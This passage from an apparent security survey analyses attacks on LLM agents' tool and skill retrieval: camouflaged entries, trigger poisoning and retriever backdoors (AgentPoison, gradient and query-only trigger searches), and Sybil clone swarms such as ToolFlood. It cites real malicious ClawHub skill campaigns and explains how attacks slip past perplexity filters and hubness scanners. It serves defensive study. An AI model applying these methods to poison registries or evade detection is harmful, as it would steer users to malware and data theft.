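ToolTweak has no harmful payload. Sneh and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary tool provider who competes with four equally suitable tools and receives usage statistics. A language model rewrites the tool's name and description for up to ten rounds, guided by how often the agent picks it. The selection rate rose from 20% to 82% for DeepSeek and to 34% for Llama 3.1. On five of the six models, a fixed boast about the tool's popularity and quality worked better than these subtler rewrites. Sneh and colleagues leave retrieval systems to future work. Jawad and Brunel compare both attacks with their own and also class them as selection-stage attacks.

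A full camouflage attack would need a description that performs well at both steps and code that does something other than what the description says. ToolHijacker covers both steps but measures only whether the agent picks the tool. CORSA covers retrieval and execution, and reports far lower success rates. The high figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often a camouflaged tool would do harm in a crowded registry.

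### The trace of a camouflaged entry

A camouflaged entry looks normal in the ranking. Its embedding is close to one kind of request and far from the rest, like that of any specialised tool. It has no keyword list or cluster of near-identical neighbours, and it may deserve to be retrieved often for certain requests.

Text filters do no better. Shi and colleagues set a perplexity threshold that would flag about 1% of benign tools, and it missed all 14 descriptions that ToolHijacker had produced without gradients. A version that scores short stretches of text separately caught one. Sneh and colleagues found that ToolTweak's descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average than the originals, and the two groups overlapped almost completely. The rewritten descriptions were usually much longer, but length is at best weak evidence of manipulation.

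The remaining sign of an attack is a mismatch between the entry's description, the permissions it requests and the behaviour of its code or instructions. If a text formatter asks for network access, the mismatch is visible before anyone reads its code. But a harmful tool's permissions may match its description. An e-mail tool needs permission to send messages, and the same permission lets it send a hidden copy to someone else. Only comparing the description with the behaviour can expose that, and this depends on finding the relevant lines of code or instructions. The best package scanner that Najjar and colleagues tried missed five of 24 CORSA skills.

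A description can also disclose harmful behaviour in harmless-sounding words. In one example from Jamshidi and colleagues, a weather tool's description says it retrieves weather data and includes relevant user context for accuracy. The last phrase is an invitation to hand over personal data, yet it matches what the tool does. The same problem arises if a tool's schema openly lists personal details as parameters. These entries hide nothing, so they fall outside the definition of camouflage, and a check for mismatches between description and behaviour would pass them. Catching them requires asking whether the task justifies the data the tool collects.

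### An honest tool with undisclosed telemetry

Mismatches are also common in honest entries. *Skill++* (2026) rewrites skill descriptions because they may misstate what a skill does or omit work that it covers. Results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that descriptions often omit much that is relevant to the task. They had a language model rewrite the descriptions of the correct skills from the full instructions, then ranked skills by name and description alone. The correct skills ranked first for 24% to 27% of tasks with the original descriptions and for 53% to 61% with the new ones.

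Most omissions of this kind only make a tool harder to find, but telemetry is more difficult to judge. Suppose a file converter works as described but also sends a usage count and crash reports to its developer's server. The description does not mention this, perhaps because the developer copied the reporting code from an earlier project. A converter that steals data would also make an undisclosed network call. Badhe and Tiwari's retrieval-stage check rejects skills whose instructions involve undisclosed network use, so it would reject both converters.

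The data a tool sends is better evidence of harmful behaviour than the fact that it sends data at all. A thief could use the contents of a user's files but would gain little from a version number or an error code. File names and error messages are intermediate cases, since they can contain private information even if the developer never meant to collect it. A reviewer may also be unable to tell from the code what a server will request later.

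A registry can avoid judging the developer's motives by requiring disclosure. The honest developer adds a sentence to the description, and an attacker must either do the same or break a rule that the registry can enforce. But a sentence about crash reports would slightly dilute the description's embedding, so in a crowded domain a competitor that doesn't disclose its telemetry could rank higher. A separate disclosure field would avoid this problem if the selector and the user could read it but the retriever didn't embed it.

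## Trigger poisoning: text that responds to chosen queries

The defining feature of a trigger-poisoned entry is that it ranks high for the queries an attacker has chosen and need not appear for any others. An attacker might, for example, want to reach only people who ask for help with one bank's payment system, not everyone who asks about money. The simplest trigger is a copy of the expected query, but an automated search can find phrases that work much better.

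Suppose the attacker's entry in the toy catalogue lies at −70 degrees. The table gives the cosine similarity of each entry to three queries.

| Entry | Query at 0° | Query at −30° | Query at −70° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tool A (20°) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Benign tool B (30°) | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Benign tool C (40°) | 0.77 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Attacker's entry (−70°) | 0.34 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

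On the ordinary query at 0 degrees, the attacker's entry ranks last with a score of 0.34. On the query at −70 degrees, it scores 1.00, while the best benign tool scores 0. The attacker does not have to predict the query exactly, since with k = 2 the entry ranks in the top two for every query between −20 and −70 degrees, because no benign tool lies in that part of the plane.

### Two meanings of "trigger"

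Badhe and Tiwari use "trigger" to mean a phrase in a tool's entry that moves the entry closer to queries users already type.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. In backdoor research, the trigger is usually a rare phrase in the query. Here the phrase moves the query's embedding towards those of the attacker's entries. An attack on ordinary queries could produce the same similarity scores, but a backdoor of this kind works only if someone puts the phrase into the request.

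Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, built such a backdoor for agents that look up past cases in a memory before they act. They planted a few false cases in the memory, each stored under an ordinary query with the trigger added. The embedding model itself stayed the same. They then searched for a trigger x that makes one quantity large and another small:

U(x) = the average of |E(q + x) − cₙ| over all sample queries q and all cluster centres cₙ,

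C(x) = the average of |E(q + x) − m(x)| over all sample queries q.

E(q + x) is the embedding of query q with the trigger inserted, the centres cₙ mark where the benign cases lie, and m(x) is the mean of the triggered queries' embeddings. When U is large, the triggered queries lie far from the benign cases, and when C is small, they lie close together, so a few planted cases can be retrieved for all of them. Two further conditions require the trigger to read naturally and the agent to carry out the harmful action.

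Chen and colleagues tested the attack on agents for driving, question answering and hospital records, planting 2 to 20 cases. For an average of 81.2% of triggered queries, all the retrieved cases came from the attacker. This is a domination rate, although they call it a retrieval success rate. Without the trigger, the agents' accuracy on their normal tasks fell by less than 1% on average. Distance from the benign cases was important. When the search ignored U, the domination rate fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for one version of the driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for the question-answering agent.

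In a public registry, an attacker using this method would need a way to get the phrase into other people's requests, such as a prompt template that many users copy.

### Backdoors in the retriever itself

Other backdoors change the embedding model. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained retrievers on 27,500 normal examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones that paired questions containing a trigger word with irrelevant passages. They then had an agent answer questions using the altered retrievers and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one. F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points on questions with the trigger and changed by at most 1.92 points on questions without it.

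The trigger can be a word as common as "author", so a user can activate the attack by accident. In this experiment, the agent wrote a new query for each round, but the system always sent the user's original question with it, so the trigger persisted through a long search. Xu and colleagues also trained retrievers to keep returning one existing document or to prolong the search. They added nothing to the document collection in any of these attacks.

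Two related attacks target particular pairs of queries and texts. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) describes an attack that edits a retriever's parameters so that chosen prompts fetch chosen passages, while other queries return largely what they did before. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) The attack in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) has triggers in both senses of the word, because it trains a code retriever to link certain words in a query with certain identifiers in code. It picks identifiers that are rare in clean code but common in vulnerable code.

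Publishers in an open registry cannot alter its embedding model, so backdoored retrievers are a risk for operators who download a model from someone they do not know. From here on, "trigger" means a phrase in the entry.

### How attackers find the phrases

An attacker who has a copy of the embedding model can use gradients to choose which tokens to replace. A gradient shows how the similarity would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Text changes only in whole tokens, so the gradient gives only an estimate of which replacements would help. The search program tries the most promising ones, measures the true similarity, keeps the best and repeats. The gradient-based version of ToolHijacker, by Shi and colleagues, tunes the retrieval part of a tool description in roughly this way on a surrogate model.

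*GASLITEing the Retrieval* gives the most detailed account of such a search. To cover several queries at once, it aims for the average of their embeddings. For planted text p and sample queries q₁ to qₙ, the search maximises

E(p) · (E(q₁) + E(q₂) + … + E(qₙ)) / n.

An optimised trigger can make a text match a single query almost perfectly. On MiniLM, which belongs to the same family as Badhe and Tiwari's encoder, the attacker's message alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with the target query. Adding a copy of the query raised this to 0.62, and an optimised trigger raised it to 0.97.

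Broader targets are harder to reach. The table shows hit rates for nine embedding models at k = 10 in a collection of 8.8 million passages. In the second and third rows, the test queries were new to the search program.

| Target | Attacker's passages | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100% on all nine models |
| Queries about one concept | 10 | above 50% on average for six of the nine |
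| Queries on any subject | 100 | 5–20% for most models |

No single text can be close to very different queries, a limit that also applies to text stuffed with keywords from several domains. Targeting only chosen queries therefore helps the attacker rank higher for them as well as avoid notice.

An attacker who doesn't have the embedding model's parameters can still compute similarities if they can call the model, and several companies sell access to their embedding models. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, a small language model generates possible continuations of a skill file, and the program keeps those that bring the file closest to the query. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues start with random strings of tokens instead. Their program scores a large batch, keeps the best fifth and makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next batch.

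This works because many embedding models are not very sensitive to word order, so a useful token helps almost anywhere in the text. Chang and colleagues prove that if each position contributed to the score independently, the number of scores the search needs would grow only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Real models do not meet that condition exactly, but the search still performs well on them.

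### Ten tokens and 21 cents

Chang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) studied document retrieval, where ranking works the same way as in tool retrieval. They split a planted text into a trigger fragment, which gets it retrieved, and an attack fragment, which carries the attacker's instructions. They took 100 queries from each of 11 public document collections, planted one text per query, and checked whether it ranked in the top five.

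The planted text was never retrieved without a trigger fragment. With a fragment of five to ten tokens, it was retrieved nearly every time in seven of the collections. The other two, MS MARCO and ArguAna, were harder, but about 15 tokens typically brought the hit rate above 80%. Copying the query into the text worked less well at the same length, with a hit rate of only about 20% on ArguAna. Chang and colleagues also tested eight embedding models on FiQA, a collection of finance questions, and found hit rates of 90% to 100%, with newer and larger models no safer than the others.

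Creating a trigger for one target query took up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. This cost $0.21 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and at most $0.76 with the most expensive model. At $0.21 each, an attacker could create triggers for a thousand expected requests for about $210, although each trigger would need its own planted text.

Stronger competition from relevant documents made some collections harder to attack. Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity between the query and the fifth-best clean document, which the planted text has to beat. On NFCorpus this similarity averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for successful attacks and 0.82 for failures. The size of the collection made no visible difference. So in a tool registry, the easiest targets would be requests that few honest tools serve well, like the query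 at −70 degrees in the toy catalogue.

The user's wording does not have to match the target query exactly. Rephrasing the query lowered the hit rate by less than ten percentage points in most collections. Chang and colleagues also tested agents that searched an archive of real company e-mails and often rewrote the user's question before searching. With a ten-token trigger, the planted e-mail still reached the top five in 98% to 100% of cases. This matters for tool search because an agent may write its own query there as well.

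Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid retrieval or rerankers, and their main results assume that the attacker can call the same embedding model as the target system.

### The ClawHub discovery experiment

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* tests triggers on real registry entries. Saha and colleagues took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompt. They added 20 tokens, about 1% of the average file, to the end of each SKILL.md file to bring it closer to a one-word query such as "email" or "travel". They then compared the new version with the original and ranked it against the 20 skills in its category.

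With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the altered skill scored higher than its original in 86.14% of cases, though this counts even tiny improvements. Its similarity rose by an average of 16.4%. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but ten places cover nearly half of a list of about 21 skills, so the top three is a better test. The table adds the results for triggers tuned on two other embedding models, BGE-base and BGE-small, and the results expected by chance.

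| Trigger tuned on | Win rate over the original | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 86% | 56% | 80% |
| BGE-base | 80% | 14% | 51% |
| BGE-small | 79% | 18% | 50% |
| Chance, one skill among 21 | – | 14% | 48% |

*Scores from OpenAI's model; triggers found by score feedback.*

Triggers tuned on OpenAI's model clearly worked, reaching the top three 56% of the time, four times the rate expected by chance. The other triggers raised the score in most cases, by 1.3% on average, but the skills still ranked about as high as expected by chance. Triggers that Saha and colleagues found with gradients on the BGE models did slightly better, reaching the top ten of OpenAI's ranking in about 60% of cases.

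The attack was also weak when the BGE models did the scoring. Triggers tuned on BGE-base by score feedback beat the original in 53% of cases on that model and 45% on BGE-small. File length may explain this. The BGE models process only the first 512 tokens, and if 20 tokens are 1% of the average file, that file has about 2,000. For many skills, a trigger at the end would therefore have had no effect.

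The choice of targets also limits how far the result applies. A person might type "email" into a registry's search box, but an agent with a task would normally send a longer, more specific request. The altered skills also already belonged to the target category, so the experiment shows that a relevant skill can climb a few places (6.7 on average with OpenAI's model), but not that an irrelevant one can appear in the results.

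### What downloads do to the ranking

ClawHub does not rank by similarity alone, so Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with a score modelled on the registry's own:

score = lexical match + vector similarity + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads).

In one test, they gave the altered skill 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills. It beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. In the other, they took the 50 newest skills on ClawHub and gave the attacker's version no downloads. It won in 94% of cases at launch but only 40% an hour later.

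The formula may explain why the advantage faded so fast. If the logarithm is natural, the first download adds 0.055 to the score, ten add 0.19 and 579 add 0.51. A trigger that raises a skill's vector similarity of 0.40 by 16.4% adds 0.066, which is less than the 0.088 an original gets from two downloads. A trigger can therefore decide the order between new skills or skills of similar popularity, but it cannot make up for a large difference in downloads.

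New entries can still be harmful. An attacker can choose a request for which no popular tool exists, or repeatedly publish new entries to use the first hour. The live registry may also behave differently from the formula, which doesn't cap the popularity term, while OpenClaw's documentation says the term is capped.

### Why triggers carry over to other models

An attacker often doesn't know which embedding model a registry uses. A trigger tuned on one model can still work on another because, as Shi and colleagues point out, different retrievers learn overlapping patterns of meaning. Two models that are both good at search must place a request near the texts that answer it, so their similarity judgments largely match. *Someone Hid It* (2026) proves that the better two models are at retrieval, the more easily an attack transfers between them. The attack in that study pushes documents down the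 ranking, but the argument applies to similarity in general.

Triggers vary widely in how well they transfer to models they were not tuned on. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), an attack on document search that preserves the meaning of the planted text, had an average top-ten hit rate of 64.7% on five retrievers it was not tuned on. In tests by Chang and colleagues, triggers tuned on one of four Qwen models had hit rates of 80% to 100% on the others. Triggers tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all eight models, including OpenAI's own, but triggers tuned on the other models reached at most 30% on OpenAI's. The result for each pair of models is a multiple of 10%, so it probably comes from only about ten queries.

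Saha and colleagues, who used the same OpenAI model, report the opposite pattern: triggers transferred well to it but poorly from it. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the good transfer refers to the win rate of about 80%, which brought almost no gain in rank, and the input limit of the BGE models may explain the poor transfer in the other direction. Both studies fit the view that an attacker who wants to rank high with OpenAI's model should tune the trigger on that model, which anyone can do for a few cents.

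Attacks transfer less reliably from lexical to dense retrieval. In *SEEM* (2025), a study of attacks on tool selection, text tuned on OpenAI's older Ada embeddings worked nearly as well on other retrievers as attacking them directly. Text tuned on BM25 did not transfer and sometimes lowered the tool's rank. Najjar and colleagues' poisoned skills transferred better from BM25, but their method rewrote whole descriptions and instructions instead of adding a few words.

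### The trace of a trigger

A search program that optimizes only for similarity often produces nonsense. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* gives the example of a skill for setting health goals that ends with a string of place names, first names and other unrelated words. A reader would notice this at once, and software that measures perplexity would flag it.

An attacker can evade a perplexity filter by requiring the text to be fluent. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* included perplexity in its search objective, and the resulting triggers passed such a filter while keeping most of their effect. Short triggers are also hard to spot because they can contain ordinary words. In the triggers that Chang and colleagues found for the finance collection, the most common token was "business". When the trigger tokens were scattered at random through the planted text, hit rates were still 80% or more on five of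 the eight models, though only 6% on OpenAI's.

When the text reads normally, the remaining sign is that the entry's rank jumps for particular queries. Statistics over all queries are a poor way to find this. In Badhe and Tiwari's catalogue of 327 benign skills, 440 test queries each return five skills, so the average skill appears in about seven lists. An attacker's entry that is retrieved for only one chosen query appears in one list, so by this measure it looks unusually unpopular.

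Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, found a similar problem with a scanner that looks for hubs, items that appear in the results of unusually many queries. They planted ten items, each aimed at a single subject, in a collection that also held 15 harmless hubs that matched a much wider range of queries. When the scanner was limited to ten alerts and looked at all queries together, it flagged only harmless hubs. It found all ten planted items when it looked only at queries about the target subject. The planted items had scored well above ordinary ones in the first scan, so allowing more alerts would have helped. But an entry aimed at a single request would stand out much less than one aimed at a whole subject, and a scan can detect it only if the sampled queries include that request or something close to it.

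The same averaging makes Badhe and Tiwari's own figure hard to interpret. Their triggers succeeded on 140 of the 440 queries (31.82%), the lowest hit rate of the four attack classes. They do not say how many of those queries the triggers were meant to match. The triggers failed on about two thirds of their targets if they were meant to match all 440 queries, but on none if they were meant to match only those 140.

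### An honest tool for a rare product

An innocent tool description can show both signs of a trigger, the odd token and the jump in rank. Suppose a developer publishes a tool that reads log files from one make of laboratory freezer, sold under the invented name Velquor. Anyone who types "Velquor" gets the tool as the first result, and almost nobody else sees it. A language model would assign the name a low probability, so the name raises the description's perplexity. If a reviewer deletes the name, the tool may drop out of the results for its own customers.

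Habler and colleagues note that normal items get most of their hits from their own subject, so a narrow range of hits is not suspicious in itself either. On their scale, where 1 means an item appears equally for all subjects, the planted single-subject items scored 0.06. A good specialised tool should also score low.

Switching to lexical retrieval would make the jump larger. The rarity weight in BM25 is usually

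ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of entries and n the number that contain the word. In a catalogue of 10,000 entries, a name that occurs in only one has a weight of 8.8, and a word that occurs in 1,000 has a weight of 2.3. One match on "Velquor" therefore counts for almost as much as matches on four common words. This is what a customer with a Velquor freezer needs, but it would help an attacker who used the name as a trigger just as much.

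A reviewer can check whether the tool's function explains why the phrase is in its description. "Velquor" refers to something the tool handles, and a description-behaviour check can confirm that the code reads those files. A tool's function would not explain a string of unrelated words, or the name of a freezer in a calendar tool's description.

The check would not stop an attacker who writes a working Velquor tool and hides harmful code in it. The tool would be accurately named and would deserve its ranking, so this would be a case of semantic camouflage that reaches very few users. A registry could keep out some impostors by reserving product names for the companies that own them, but this would also exclude independent developers, who may be the only people willing to write a tool for a little-known freezer.

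## Sybil clones: filling the results with copies

In Sybil cloning, one party publishes many entries that look like independent competitors and together take more places on the top-k list than one entry could. Keyword stuffing, semantic camouflage and trigger poisoning are ways of writing a single entry, so an attacker can combine any of them with cloning by applying them to each copy.

Suppose the attacker publishes three clones in the toy catalogue, at 15, 16 and 17 degrees from the query. All three score above 0.95, ahead of tool A at 0.94. With k = 2, clones take both places, and the selector receives no benign tools. The two clones appear to come from different developers. If the registry removes one of them, the third takes its place.

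### Cheap identities

The name "Sybil" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002) by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, and refers to a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which guard against a faulty or hostile computer by giving the same job to several computers, a protection that fails if one party secretly runs them all.

A computer in such a network knows the others only through messages. Douceur considered two ways it could check whether two identities belong to different parties. It can make them all solve a demanding task at the same time, but a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. It can also accept identities that others vouch for, but false identities can vouch for each other. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is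 always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

A registry is a central authority, so this argument doesn't rule out checking publishers' identities, but many open registries don't check them. According to Jawad and Brunel, publishing on self-service catalogues such as the official MCP Registry and Smithery requires only a free GitHub account or a cheap domain name. By default, these catalogues do not verify identities, limit the number of entries or review content in advance, and they usually act on abuse only after an agent has used the entry.

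ClawHub's requirements are slightly stricter. A publisher's GitHub account must be at least one week old, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, or 14 days old, according to a user's publishing guide on ClawHub. The registry also checks that publishers control the owner name they use and starts automated security checks on each release, according to OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids rotating accounts to evade publisher limits and flooding search results with near-identical skills.

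An attacker can register a batch of accounts and wait two weeks. If a registry allowed ten entries per account, 145 entries would take 15 accounts. Without such a limit, one account is enough, because a dense retriever compares texts regardless of who published them.

Stricter identity checks make the attack harder, but attackers can also steal verified identities. Jawad and Brunel cite the Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025, which used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages on npm, a JavaScript code registry, under their real owners' names.

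### What copies add and what variety adds

Identical copies of an entry get the same score for any query, so they rise and fall together. Suppose the attacker publishes m copies, and r benign tools score higher than they do. The number of places the copies take is then

min(m, k − r) if r < k, and 0 otherwise.

The attacker gets a hit whenever r is less than k, regardless of m. More copies therefore take more places on the lists that one copy would have reached, but they do not reach any new lists. To dominate a list, the attacker needs at least k copies and no benign tool that scores higher, so k copies dominate exactly those queries for which a single copy would have ranked first. In the single-task test of ToolHijacker, the malicious tool ranked first for 89% of requests, so five identical copies would have dominated 89% of the lists.

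Copies also help the attacker when they don't fill the whole list. A selector choosing at random from five results would pick an attacker's entry 20% of the time if the list contained one, and 80% of the time if it contained four copies.

To reach more queries, the attacker has to vary the wording of the entries and spread them across a range of requests, forming a covering swarm. The attack succeeds if any one entry makes the list. In the toy catalogue, a second query at 50 degrees would normally return benign tools C and B as its two results.

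| Attacker's entries | Places taken, query at 0° | Places taken, query at 50° |
|---|---|---|
| Three clones at 15°, 16° and 17° | 2 | 0 |
| Thirty clones between 15° and 17° | 2 | 0 |
| Two varied entries at 15° and 45° | 1 | 1 |
| Four varied entries at 15°, 16°, 45° and 55° | 2 | 2 |

Two varied entries are enough to appear in the results for both queries, while thirty clones appear in the results for only one. Filling the top k results for both queries takes k entries near each query.

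In practice, clones are rarely exact copies, so the 15 clones in Badhe and Tiwari's test may have varied enough to raise the hit rate somewhat.

### How ToolFlood builds a swarm

ToolFlood, which Jawad and Brunel published in March 2026, is a covering attack. An entry covers a query if the cosine distance between them (1 minus their cosine similarity) is at most a chosen threshold δ, a condition the attacker can test on a surrogate model. Jawad and Brunel mostly used δ = 0.3, which corresponds to a similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

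The attack has two phases:

1. A language model reads a random sample of 20 expected requests and writes ten tool names and descriptions relevant to all of them. After 1,000 rounds there is a pool of 10,000 candidates.
2. A program picks the candidate that covers the most requests, then the one that adds the most to what is still missing, and so on. It stops counting a request once k entries cover it, since further entries there would be wasted.

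The quota of k entries per request follows from what domination requires. Let a⁽ᵏ⁾(q) be the distance from query q to the k-th nearest attacker entry, and b⁽¹⁾(q) the distance to the nearest benign tool. The attacker dominates the list exactly when

a⁽ᵏ⁾(q) < b⁽¹⁾(q).

In the toy catalogue with k = 2, the second-nearest clone lies at a distance of 0.039 and tool A at 0.060, so the condition holds. An attacker who has not read the competing entries doesn't know b⁽¹⁾(q) and uses δ as a guess at it. If k of the attacker's entries lie within δ of the query and every benign tool lies farther away, the attacker dominates. On ToolBench, a test catalogue of 11,759 tools, the average distance from a request to the nearest benign tool was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the task, so a threshold of 0.3 was usually strict enough.

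A stricter threshold makes domination more reliable but takes more entries.

| Threshold δ | Entries needed | Domination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 282 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 203 | 96% |
| 0.30 | 149 | 86% |
| 0.40 | 71 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 37 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 16 | 14% |

The number of entries required also grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. Quotas of 1, 2, 5 and 10 required 28, 59, 145 and 311 entries, or about 30 per place. An attacker who prepares for a list of five dominates 82% of requests when the list has five places, and still dominates 52% when it has ten.

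### What ToolFlood achieved

Jawad and Brunel defined ten tasks for ToolBench, such as route planning and checking e-mail addresses, with 150 requests each. They built each swarm from 100 of a task's requests and tested it on the other 50. The swarms, averaging 145 entries, dominated 91% of the test requests, and three OpenAI models chose an attacker entry for 95% to 96% of them.

The reported 145 entries, about 1.2% of the catalogue, are the average for one task. Covering all ten tasks would take about 1,450 entries, or 12% of the catalogue, unless swarms for different tasks overlapped.

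Adding many entries achieved almost nothing by itself. When Jawad and Brunel added 200 ordinary-looking entries without aiming them at any request, the selection rate on ToolBench was at most 1%. On MetaTool, which has only 199 tools, adding 200 entries doubled the size of the catalogue, but the selection rate was still below 5%.

They also compared ToolFlood with PoisonedRAG, which they adapted from question answering to tools. Each PoisonedRAG entry combines one expected request, copied word for word, with a generated sentence that has a similar meaning. With 100 entries per task on ToolBench, PoisonedRAG dominated 82% of the test requests, none of which it had copied. Requests for the same task lie close together in the embedding space, so a large set of copied requests can also fill the results for other requests, even though the attack wasn't designed to do this. The next table compares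 the two attacks at equal numbers of entries, with GPT-4o-mini as the selector.

| Entries | Domination: ToolFlood | Domination: PoisonedRAG | Selection: ToolFlood | Selection: PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 15% | 64% | 54% |
| 10 | 61% | 38% | 81% | 67% |
| 15 | 71% | 54% | 86% | 85% |
| 25 | 81% | 72% | 93% | 88% |

ToolFlood's planning helps most when entries are scarce. With 15 entries, it still dominates far more lists, but the selection rates are almost equal.

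The Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolTweak, which use descriptions written to make the selector more likely to choose a tool, show the same split. Jawad and Brunel added several optimised entries from each attack to MetaTool, and the retriever ranked them as usual. The results below are with GPT-4o as the selector.

| Attack | Domination, 10 entries | Selection, 10 entries | Domination, 30 entries | Selection, 30 entries |
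|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFlood | 76% | 77% | 90% | 88% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 45% | 77% | 67% | 80% |
| ToolTweak | 28% | 75% | 54% | 74% |

With ten entries, all three attacks had about the same selection rate. An attacker who only wants the agent to choose a malicious tool therefore gains little from filling all the results with malicious tools if their descriptions are persuasive. Filling them all matters more to an attacker who wants to hide the benign tools, or who faces a selector that would pick a better option if it were listed.

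Some of the figures are questionable. With GPT-4o-mini as the selector, ToolTweak's domination rate fell from 34% to 26% when the number of entries rose from 10 to 30. Adding entries to a set cannot lower its domination rate, so the larger set must have contained different, weaker entries. Jawad and Brunel report a domination rate of 84% for 30 ToolFlood entries on ToolBench in one test, but their breakdown by task averages 41%. The selection rates are closer, at 91% to 93% in the test and 79% in the breakdown.

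The domination rate ranged from 16% for financial questions to 72% for air quality across the ten tasks. It correlated only weakly (r = 0.37) with a request's distance from the nearest benign tool, although the condition for domination implies that requests far from any benign tool should be the easiest to flood.

The attack does not depend much on the exact wording of a request. When Jawad and Brunel rephrased, lengthened or shortened the test requests, the selection rate stayed within two percentage points of the original. Domination fell most, from 89% to 78%, when they cut requests to eight words. An open embedding model with 22 million parameters served as a surrogate at least as well as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Jawad and Brunel put the cost of the model calls at about 26 cents.

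A selector that receives only attacker entries can still select none of them, but it seldom does. Under attack, GPT-4o selected none for 7% of requests, up from 2%, and GPT-4o-mini for 4%. Selecting none also doesn't help users complete their tasks, because the suitable tools remain hidden.

### Near-duplicates over ten rounds

Yeon and colleagues' test, Top-N Saturation, was closer to cloning in the strict sense. It used 300 benign tools and a results list of ten. In each round, a language model wrote five near-duplicates of a tool suited to the request. A program then copied parameter schemas, replaced letters in the names with Cyrillic look-alikes, and added labels such as "v2" or "official". The agent's choice in one round guided the copies in the next.

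As in the selector test, a trial failed if any round failed. Over 1,000 trials, the upper limit on the probability of success was 0.81 with no added tools, 0.55 after one round, 0.33 after five and 0.20 after ten. The near-duplicates pushed the correct tool off the list in 21% of one-round trials and in 89% of trials within ten rounds.

The 89% figure doesn't fit the method as described. Each round's five copies are supposed to replace the previous five, so there should never be more than five at once. Five copies can push a tool off a list of ten only if it already ranked sixth or lower. Yet in one of the published examples, near-duplicates fill all ten places by the fifth round, so the copies probably accumulated. In that case, the result comes from a much heavier attack, with up to 50 copies among 300 benign tools.

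Other results fit the formula for copies better. When the number of new tools per round rose from one to five to ten, the upper limit fell from 0.47 to 0.20 to 0.08. On a second catalogue, lengthening the list from 5 to 15 places raised the upper limit from 0.08 to 0.28. A longer list leaves more room for legitimate tools alongside the same number of copies.

### Clone campaigns in real registries

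Attackers have published templated skills in large numbers. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The security company found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills had professional-looking documentation with instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware.

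Most of them belonged to families of skills whose names differed only by a random suffix. One family had 29 for summarising YouTube videos, and another had 17 for Google Workspace. By 16 February 2026, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

VPN Central reports a higher count, saying that researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts by 5 February and that one account had published 677 of them. This report is second-hand, and its total is hard to reconcile with Koi's. But if the figure for that account is roughly right, ClawHub had no effective limit on entries per publisher at the time.

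The family of 29 had more than enough copies to fill a list of five results. Koi does not report search rankings, so it is unknown whether they did. ClawHub's score includes popularity, which works against new entries. The copies also let the campaign survive when moderators remove some of them, which may have been the main reason for publishing so many.

A second campaign spread its copies more widely. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two registries that index public GitHub repositories, and confirmed 157 as malicious by running them in isolation. One publisher was behind 85 of these. It presented each as a tool for a different brand, across 15 industries from finance to healthcare, but all contained the same 26 lines of text, including an assurance that the user's credentials were safe.

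A retriever that indexes only names and descriptions places each of these 85 skills near requests about its own brand, so for that retriever they are not clones. Such a set raises the attacker's hit rate across many subjects but takes only one place on each results list. If the index includes the full instructions, the shared lines pull the embeddings closer together, though the brand-specific text still keeps them apart. The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them.

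### The trace of a clone family

Clones form a dense cluster in the embedding space, so a registry can find them by comparing entries. In the toy catalogue, the clones at 15 and 17 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Clones also appear together in search results, so a registry can look for entries that repeatedly do so.

A covering swarm need not form such a cluster. Suppose two entries each have a similarity of 0.7 to a query, the minimum for coverage at δ = 0.3. If the rest of their wording is unrelated, their similarity to each other is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A search for near-duplicates would miss them, although both cover the same request. The remaining sign in the index is a burst of new entries around the same requests.

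Shared instructions and code can reveal that tools with different descriptions belong to the same family. The 85 brand impersonators had 26 lines in common, which a simple text comparison would find. An attacker can have a language model reword the instructions for each copy, but giving every copy its own code and server to receive stolen data takes more work. ToolFlood's entries have none of these links, because Jawad and Brunel wrote only names and descriptions for them. An attacker who only wants to hide benign tools could do the same.

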